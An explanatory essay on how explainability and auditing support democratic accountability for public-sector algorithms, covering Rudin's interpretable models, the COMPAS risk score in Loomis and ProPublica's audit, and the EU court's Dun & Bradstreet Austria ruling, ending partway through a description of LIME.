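# Auditable and black-box AI under democratic oversight: what explainability can and cannot guarantee for public accountability

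## What black-box, explainable and auditable mean, and what accountability requires

An automated decision system is a program whose output decides something about a person or guides the official who decides. Police forces use them to predict where crimes will occur, school districts to rate teachers, fire departments to choose which buildings to inspect first, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some apply rules that a person wrote. Others rely on machine learning, in which a program adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit many past examples, called training data. The result is a model. According to the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, a survey of 142 US federal agencies published in 2020 found that 45 percent had experimented with machine learning.

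People affected by such a system often cannot find out how it reached its result. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model named IMPACT to identify weak teachers and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex, and its details were proprietary. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh recounts in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that the fired teachers found nobody who could tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher and colleague of theirs, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

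Proposals to deal with this use several terms, including transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability. Politicians and companies often use them interchangeably, but a system can have one of these qualities without the others.

### Three sources of opacity

A model is a black box when the people judging it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three reasons. A company or state may keep the workings secret. The people judging the model may lack the technical skill to understand what is disclosed. Or the model may be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

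Secrecy is a legal and commercial matter, and the remedy is a duty to disclose, imposed by statute, court order or the contract under which an agency buys the software. Trade-secret law is a common obstacle, limiting access under both the US Freedom of Information Act and EU data protection law, as the public administration scholar Madalina Busuioc (2020) points out in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*. The agency that bought a tool often cannot see how it works either.

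Disclosure does little for people who lack the skill to interpret what is disclosed. A judge who cannot read code learns little from the source code of a risk score. The judge also needs training, a plain explanation of the method, or an expert to read the code for the court.

Complexity is hard to overcome with either remedy. A neural network, the type of model behind most recent advances in AI, passes its input through layers of simple calculating units. In a network that sorts photographs into cats and non-cats, early layers respond to edges and gradients, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns such as faces. Such a network can have hundreds of layers and millions of weights, and today's language models are far larger. Anyone with access can print out the weights, but nobody can tell from them why the network classified a particular photograph as a cat. The remaining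 options are to build a simpler model, add a separate method that produces explanations, or test what the system does without examining its inner workings.

A reform usually removes only one source of opacity. If a city publishes the weights of a neural network, the network is still complex even though it is no longer secret. Teaching judges statistics does not give them access to code that a vendor refuses to release. The Washington teachers faced a model that was both private and complex, so disclosure alone might not have given them an answer.

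### Interpretable models, explanations and audits

Explainability covers two ways of making a system understandable. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The other is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the model produces it, usually because the model is too complex to follow.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives two examples of interpretable models that predict whether someone will be arrested again. The first is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The second is a points score with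 five items. Two or more prior arrests add a point, an age at release between 18 and 24 adds a point, and an age of 40 or above subtracts one. A total of 1 means a 50 percent risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 2 means 73.1 percent. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2. Anyone can check the sum by hand and see that the same person at 30 would have scored 1.

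No human picked these rules and points. For the rule list, a program searched for the model with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the amount of error the designer will accept to be rid of one rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Simplicity is thus something a designer can demand of a learned model. The price is a harder computing problem and more work from people who know the field.

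Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box in every case, because it would then itself be the model and the agency would not need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is therefore wrong 10 percent of the time. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reason for them. For example, if a model predicts arrest from age and criminal record, and both correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce its predictions fairly well from race. An explanation based on the second model would name race as the reason, although the original model never used it. Other explanations leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows heat maps that mark which parts of a photograph a network used as evidence for a label, and the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

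Rudin concludes from this that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. Contrary to a common belief that simpler models are weaker, Rudin maintains that interpretable models are seldom less accurate when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or number of arrests. The claim is most persuasive for data of that kind. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains for images, where interpretability is much harder to define. Nor has anyone built a model with only three rules that can replace a language model for reading contracts.

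A system is auditable when someone other than its operator can test claims about it against evidence. Unlike interpretability, which is a feature of the model, auditability depends on who may see what, so it comes in degrees. COMPAS is a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Rudin thinks, judging by its documentation, that it would count as an interpretable model if it were not proprietary. But while the formula stays secret, outsiders cannot check the arithmetic or confirm that the software uses the formula in the manual. By contrast, anyone can run a published neural network on ten thousand test cases and count its errors for men and for women, even though nobody can follow how it reaches any single result.

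### What an operator can open

Six kinds of material can come into an outsider's hands, and they answer different questions.

| Material | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Results (past outputs, ideally matched with what happened afterwards) | How often is the system wrong, and about whom? |
| Query access (permission to send inputs and see the outputs) | What happens to the output when one detail of a case changes? |
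| Source code | Which steps did the programmers write, and do those steps match the law? |
| The trained model | What exactly does the system compute in a given case? |
| Training data | Which examples did the model learn from, and whom do they leave out or misdescribe? |
| Internal documents | What was the system for, what did the operator know, and who approved it? |

The value of source code varies most. Where programmers wrote the rules by hand, the code is the complete decision procedure, which is the basis of the argument for open code in public administration. Where a model learned from data, the code may show only how the training ran, and the rest is in the weights. Results reveal less, but outsiders can sometimes gather them without the operator's help. Busuioc notes that journalists found the patterns in COMPAS scores by comparing predictions with later arrests, without seeing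 the code. For the most advanced AI models, the debate is mostly about whether outsiders should get query access or access to the model itself, since the developers control both.

An explanation of an individual decision goes to one person and concerns one case, so it fits none of these rows. A common form is the counterfactual explanation, which states what change in a person's data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that they would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The applicant can use this, but cannot tell from it whether the lender treats other people the same way.

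### Accountability as a relation

None of this material amounts to accountability by itself. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) provides the standard definition in public administration, which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, court or audit office.

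Bovens divides accountability into three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, why. The forum then questions the actor, and can challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine or forced resignation to the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes giving an account from volunteering information. He words this part loosely so that the definition covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can be very effective at securing redress. The forum can also rely on other bodies to act. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave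 parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency.

Publishing documents does not meet this definition, because no particular forum has to scrutinise them. Consulting citizens before a system goes live may well improve the system, but it does not meet the definition either, because an account concerns conduct that has already taken place.

Busuioc applies the three stages to AI in government. The actors are still human, namely the managers who buy a system, the officials who use it and the firm that supplies it. In most public uses the model advises an official rather than deciding alone, so a forum needs to ask both how the model reached its output and what the official did with it. People tend to over-rely on automated recommendations, which psychologists call automation bias, and an explanation of the model does not show whether an official did so. Busuioc also shows how a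 failure at one stage carries over to the next. A forum without information cannot ask pointed questions, and without answers it has trouble establishing that anything went wrong, so it has no grounds for a remedy.

Even an honest official may be unable to give a proper account of a decision. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), which combines a philosophical analysis with a review of 16 sets of guidelines, describes a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with rating software. Her managers encourage her to use it in every case, and nobody has taught her its limits. If a rejected applicant asks for her reasons, she can truthfully say that the ranking looked like the fairest method she had time for, but the software does not suit that post. Her managers and the software's designers share the responsibility, but they may have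 no obligation to answer to the applicant.

According to the same work, auditing counts as accountability only if the auditor has a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, and somebody, perhaps a court, can impose sanctions when the answers do not come. Citizens then control the agency indirectly, through the legislature that wrote the auditor's powers into law, and the auditor must also answer to the public. An auditor who sees only what a company chooses to show gets information but has no right to question the company and receive truthful answers.

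Explainability therefore helps mainly with the information and questioning stages. With a readable points score, a defendant can see what counted and a lawyer has something to dispute, but the score does not give a judge the power to set the decision aside. Even at the questioning stage, an accurate explanation can be of little use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the legal scholars Edwards and Veale with the point that a correct account of what a model weighed is not a meaningful explanation if the person cannot use it to contest or correct the result.

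### Whether governments owe people an explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether people can claim explanations as a right. Vredenburgh argues that they can, because people have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their conduct around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. The need is most pressing in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and whose officials hold power over them, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers. The interest supports a right only if it is weighty and under threat, explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, and the burden of providing them is tolerable. Vredenburgh holds that explanations of the rules meet these conditions, whether the opacity comes from an algorithm or a traditional bureaucracy.

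*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* makes a more directly political argument. It describes a hypothetical software company that sells a government a tool for making important decisions about citizens. The company's chief executive has built in sounder principles than the officials asked for, and the officials do not understand the tool well enough to notice. Citizens end up better off, but a benevolent technocracy has replaced self-government. If that is a loss, then officials owe citizens answers even if the answers improve no outcome and few citizens ever ask. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy in itself.

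The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases no such right exists. They argue that an explanation, whether of one decision or a whole system, is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or a worse way than others to get what people want from it. For example, someone wrongly refused a benefit may get it through a fresh review of the file, without anyone explaining the model. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of comparable areas of social and natural science policy. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right.

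Pamuk accepts that governments must justify themselves but objects to the explanations now on offer because they shift the balance of power. Suppose a child protection system gave parents counterfactual explanations, telling them to stop drinking or move if they wanted to keep their child. The parents would know what to do but could not judge whether the advice made sense. They would have little choice but to follow it, which would give the state more power over their private lives. Full technical transparency instead makes people depend on the experts who can read the material, and those experts often work for the companies that build the systems.

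The evidence for this second worry comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a model's risk score when deciding which reports about children to investigate. The county was unusually open. It published much of its data and its method, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher observe the screening centre. Academics then disagreed about whether the tool was biased, and in Pamuk's account the dispute never reached a public forum where the families concerned could take part. That is a fair description of transparency without accountability, but people rely on experts outside algorithms too, such as lawyers to read statutes. Vredenburgh's version of the right includes experts who help free of charge, and a legally empowered auditor is another way to make expertise work for the public, though much depends on whom the experts answer to.

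Pamuk proposes a system-level justification, in which officials publicly explain why the system pursues its target, how well it meets that target, and who gains and loses across society. The main example is the grading algorithm that the UK government used in 2020 after it cancelled school-leaving exams because of Covid-19. The algorithm used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their students. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the largest reductions. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts, although Pamuk thought the algorithm was lawful.

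Pamuk credits the government's explanations with making this possible. They probably helped people to assign blame, but the harm was plain before any explanation, because a whole year group received its grades together and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. A family that a screening tool singles out for investigation has no such group to compare results with. Pamuk acknowledges that a justification has force only where the public is engaged and has effective ways to sanction officials.

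## COMPAS: judging a secret risk score by its results

A defendant with a high risk score has no year group to compare results with, because the score comes in a court file about one person. The company that sells the software also keeps the formula secret. Two challenges to COMPAS, the American score for the risk of reoffending, culminated within two months of each other in 2016. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a convicted man argued that judges should not use a score whose formula the defendant cannot see. A team of reporters, who could not see the formula either, collected the scores of thousands of people in one Florida county and checked which of them police had arrested again.

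### The score and the Loomis judgment

Northpointe, now trading as equivant, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. Staff complete a questionnaire using the person's criminal file and an interview. From the answers, the software assesses needs, such as housing or drug treatment. It also produces three risk scores from 1 to 10, one for the period before trial, one for any new crime and one for violent crime. A score ranks the person against a comparison group, so a 7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of reoffending.

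Hundreds of such tools exist, and many simply add up points for factors like age and criminal record. Probation and parole departments used them first. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that by 2016 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing and Indiana's highest court encouraged it. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. COMPAS remains in use. In 2026 the University of New Mexico published *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, which tests the score on four years of records from a jail in that state.

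Loomis's case began with a drive-by shooting in which prosecutors believed he had driven the car. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing put him at high risk on all three scales. It also included the corrections department's warning that risk scores should not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community, ruled out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

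Defendants have a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information. Loomis argued that he could not check a score's accuracy without knowing how it weighs its inputs. His expert witness testified that the court did not even know whether the software had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge in July 2016 without a dissent. It reasoned that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers, including one that recorded 12 previous arrests, and he could argue that other facts made the score wrong. This gives a defendant some protection against typing errors but does not reveal how the answers were weighted. Someone who confirms the 12 arrests still cannot tell whether they raised the score by one point or five.

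The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. They must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that Northpointe keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about racial disparity. The report must also state that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), summed up the ruling as a requirement to warn judges.

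The court knew little about the tool it was ruling on. Loomis argued that the software counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the software assessed men and women alike, then compared each person with others of the same sex. The parties could not settle the point because the formula was secret. The court held that using gender makes the scores more accurate, but it did not determine which account was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

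In Bovens's terms, the court was a forum with full power over the consequences but very little information. It avoided the problem by accepting the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and finding that the judge had therefore given the score little or no weight. No outsider can test such a statement. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote the legal scholar Brandon Garrett on the irony that the ruling relies on judges' freedom to discount the score, even though judges understand the calculation no better than the defence does.

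### An audit from public records

The reporters worked for ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, and published their findings in May 2016. Northpointe had told them the basics of the formula, including that education and employment count, but withheld the calculations, according to *Machine Bias*. The reporters therefore judged the score by its results, using a method they describe in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

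The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. Through a records request to the sheriff's office, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom staff had assessed before trial. They matched names and dates of birth against about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, running to April 2016. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as a reoffender if a new offence, other than a traffic ticket, led to a jail booking within two years.

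COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low. The reporters treated scores of 5 or more as higher risk and calculated error rates for the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, 6,150 of whom were black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share labelled higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
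| Of those with a new arrest, share labelled low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among people who stayed out of jail, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. The gap remained when the reporters raised the cut-off and counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. The false positive rate was then 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

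In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued that a given label meant the same risk for black and white defendants, since about six in ten of those labelled higher risk in each group were arrested again. ProPublica accepted that figure but replied that the wrong predictions tended to overstate the risk of black defendants and understate that of white defendants. The criminologists Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluding that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show bias.

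ProPublica published its data and calculations, so others could check its analysis. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how the reporters had built their two-year samples. They had kept too many reoffenders, which inflates the rearrest rates but leaves the false positive and false negative rates largely unchanged. The central finding therefore still holds, though the shares of 51 and 39 percent are too high.

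Two months later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the audit among the studies behind its caution about how the score treats minority offenders. The reporters' work gave the judges evidence that neither Loomis nor the state could have found in his file.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were using different measures of fairness, and the measures conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes:

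FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group with a new arrest. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled higher risk who have a new arrest. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool labelled low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool labelled higher risk.

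Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for two groups of 1,000 people each. In one group p is 0.5, so 500 people have a new arrest. Because the FNR is 0.4, the tool labels 60 percent of them, or 300 people. Because the PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60 percent of everyone with the label, so the tool has labelled 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore 200 of the 500 people without a new arrest, or 40 percent.

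In the other group p is 0.4. The tool catches 240 of the 400 people with a new arrest and labels 400 people in all, 160 of them wrongly. Those 160 are about 27 percent of the 600 people without a new arrest, which is the false positive rate. Labeled people are equally likely to have a new arrest in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of people with a new arrest. But people without a new arrest are far more likely to be labeled in the first group.

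Broward County's base rates differed in the same way. No tool could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe there unless it predicted perfectly, and publishing the formula would not have changed that. A designer can only choose which measure to give up. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept the same PPV for both groups and lowered black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants, it would have to miss about 70 percent of black reoffenders, compared with 28 percent in the data. Setting a different cut-off for each group can equalise both error rates, but the same label then stands for a different risk depending on race.

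How much the difference in false positive rates matters depends on what the label is used for. If only defendants labelled higher risk were jailed, each for 12 months, then among people who would not have been arrested again, black defendants in Broward County would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants. That is 12 months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label instead led to a place on a helpful programme, more black defendants would get one.

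An audit can expose this choice, but deciding who should bear the mistakes is a political matter. Amsterdam's officials later had to make such a decision when they picked a fairness measure for a welfare model. Faults in the records also distort an audit's results. Chouldechova points out that an arrest is a poor stand-in for an offence, since US police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates are misleading, and so is every measure in the table.

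### Whether courts need a secret formula

Rudin asks why courts should accept a secret formula if a public one predicts equally well. The three-rule list described earlier, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, came from a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). Using the Broward County data, the program found the list in under a minute and proved that no other list scores better on its objective. According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates on the county's data. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise, and that a simple model using two facts about a defendant did as well as COMPAS.

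By ProPublica's counts, the COMPAS labels were right for only 65 percent of defendants, and predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right for 55 percent. The comparison shows that the secret formula added little in this county, and that a judge should not put much faith in either model's prediction about one person.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had not tested their model on an independent sample and had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of those items serve the needs assessment. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. This correction weakens Rudin's argument that long forms lead to mistakes. If staff mistype 1 percent of answers, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain an error, but only 23 percent of those with 26. Errors in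 almost a quarter of forms would still be serious in a system that decides who is released.

Rudin also makes an argument that does not depend on the number of inputs. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current charge is, and a judge is supposed to take that into account separately. But a judge who cannot see how much age or past arrests already affect the score cannot tell how far to adjust it for the charge, or for a defendant's progress in a drug treatment programme. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know the current charge is missing.

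On this basis Rudin proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require sellers to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. A court or purchasing agency could enforce either rule. Rudin argues that sellers now profit from complexity while prisoners suffer from the mistakes. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) similarly complains that commercial secrecy prevents any independent guarantee of performance. But it defends risk assessment itself, crediting it with reducing costs, imprisonment and racial disparity in some places.

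Even with criminal records, which suit this argument because they are tables of ages and counts, a simple model can be unjust. The CORELS list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, because black defendants in the county were younger on average. In their later reply to critics, Rudin and colleagues wrote that they do not recommend using the list. They value it because people can see what it computes and criticise it. Their reply also printed the list with slightly different ages, 19 to 20 and 21 to 22 instead of 18 to 20 and 21 to 23, a discrepancy any reader can spot.

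More recently, researchers have observed that a prediction task seldom has a single best model. They call the models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set contains every model whose error is at most ε above the lowest achievable error, where ε is a small margin the researcher sets. Two models in the set can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular defendant, or rely on different facts. If the set is large, a designer who picks a secret or discriminatory model cannot claim that accuracy required it.

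The idea also limits what an outside auditor can infer. Aaron Fisher, Rudin and Francesca Dominici (2019) examined all the models that closely imitate COMPAS and looked for those that depend most and least on race. If both kinds fit the scores, an auditor cannot tell from a close imitation whether COMPAS itself uses race.

Jails have to decide whether the tool they already own still works. The New Mexico study recommends continual revalidation because institutions and the people in them change. The Wisconsin court had given a similar warning ten years earlier. The Bernalillo jail's previous validation dates from 2020 and is credited to Jackson and Mendoza, the surnames of the two people who answered Rudin's criticism for Northpointe that year. Testing by a university is a step towards independence, but it checks only the results, and the formula remains secret.

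### Trying to rebuild the formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) made the most determined attempt to get past that limit in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which presents the violence score as a weighted sum but omits the weights. Being older and having a later first arrest lower the score, while a history of violence or noncompliance and problems with work and education raise it.

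The team used ProPublica's data, with probation records added, and looked for the people who should have the lowest possible score at each age, those with no known record before their current arrest. If the printed formula were exact, these people's scores would fall in a straight line as age rises, but the line was bent. Each extra year lowered the raw violence score by 0.205 up to the age of about 22, but by only 0.026 after about 48. A year of age counts roughly eight times as much for a teenager as for a fifty-year-old.

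Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores and reported that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar records, ages and later arrests. The model grouped ages into three broad bands. If COMPAS scores a 19-year-old very differently from a 24-year-old, and black defendants are younger on average, these bands can make an effect of age look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score. Adding race to the other facts barely improved the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS scores depend at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

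They could offer this only as a hypothesis because they lacked the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on drug use, which might stand in for race or poverty. One item covers how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The team also found the score surprisingly unrelated to criminal history, but the company replied that COMPAS counts arrests, while the team had counted charges. When the team redid the analysis with arrests, a somewhat clearer pattern appeared. Without the formula, outsiders could not have noticed the mistake until the company chose to point it out.

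Northpointe also said the printed equation was an informal description, because a guide for practitioners was not the place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. It added that every agency using the tool has full access to the variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that "the agency" does not include the person who gets the score, but they welcomed the company's effort to make its model public under a patent.

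Some scores remained unexplained. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. The team suspected that someone had entered data incorrectly or omitted it, but they could not rule out that the formula gives this score even with correct data.

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after the parole board had turned him down, and he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. With a published points system, he could have recalculated the score by hand. Rerunning the software with the correct answer would also have shown whether the error mattered, without revealing the formula. This gives some support to Karlan and Kugelberg's view that a fresh review can do more for a person than an explanation. But such a review requires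 someone with access to the software and a board willing to consider the result.

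## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: what a person is owed as an explanation

European Union law gives people a statutory right to information about the logic of an automated decision, a right that neither Loomis nor Rodríguez had. It comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and lawyers disagreed for years about how much it required. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

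### The customer and the two scores

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer, called CK in court papers, because an automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency formerly named Bisnode Austria, had made the assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic it had used.

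The agency challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to tell CK no more than it already had. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, finding that CK could not understand from this statement how the agency had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour, and that the agency had not properly justified withholding the rest.

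After the ruling became final, the agency gave CK no further information. She asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the agency comply, but the city refused, saying the agency had already met its obligation. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to decide exactly what the agency must hand over and appointed an expert to advise it.

The expert thought CK needed at least the personal data that went into her score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought the agency should supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

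The Vienna court had good reason to want the agency's explanation checked. The information the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that if nobody could verify an explanation, any company could supply a false one and the right would be worthless. It referred its questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022. By then CK had won before an authority and a court, but the contradictory information was still the only explanation she had.

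### What the Court of Justice required

The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the agency that calculates the score, which knows far more about it than the phone company that acts on it.

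In CK's case the court based its reasoning on the right to contest a decision. People cannot challenge a decision effectively if they do not understand the reasons for it, so the information they receive must be good enough to support a challenge. From this the court derived a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it gave in the person's own case. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and clearly, even if the model is complicated.

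Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the right to an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court of Justice was thinking of a customer reading a letter. The expert's list, by contrast, had the formula near the top, and Loomis asked for the weights so that his side could test the score. CK can use a short explanation in plain language more easily than a formula, but a specialist can check the formula more easily.

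The court suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient, as one way of meeting the standard, to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. Suppose CK learned that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years longer. She could then point out that the agency had her moving date wrong, or argue that frequent moves are a poor guide to whether she pays her phone bill. The court left the choice to the Vienna judges because, as its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes, it interprets EU law and the national court then decides the dispute.

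The words "actually applied" matter because there were two contradictory results. The Court of Justice held that if the phone operator acted on a profile CK never saw, she is entitled to see it, and the agency must explain why it differs from the result she was sent. The agency cannot explain a simpler calculation instead. The court did not give CK a general right to all the material she would need to verify the explanation herself, but she can check her own personal data under a separate part of Article 15.

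A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy may limit what the person receives, but it should not lead to a refusal of all information. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court of Justice held that a country may not decide the outcome of this weighing in advance.

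The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

In Wisconsin, by contrast, the justices ruled on COMPAS without learning how it weighed its inputs. The European procedure discloses the secret to someone with the power to act on it, who may still need help to understand it, as the Vienna court did. The procedure also depends on companies knowing about the duty. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to make its members aware of the judgment.

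### Three ways to produce an explanation

An agency that adds up a few factors can explain a score by describing the sum. Companies with complex models often turn to post-hoc methods, and three of the best known are LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. One small example is enough to compare them. A hypothetical lender scores applicants on two facts, whether they have long lived at the same address (A) and whether they have a steady job (B).

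| | No steady job | Steady job |
|---|---|---|
| **No long-standing address** | 20 | 40 |
| **Long-standing address** | 30 | 80 |

An address alone adds 10 points and a job alone adds 20, but together they add 60. The applicant has both and scores 80. How much of that score should be attributed to each?

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, answers by building a simple model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of one case. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). The program makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each through the model and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and makes the formula fit best for the copies that most resemble the applicant. In outline, it looks for the formula with the lowest value of

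(error on the altered copies, weighted by closeness) + (complexity of the formula).

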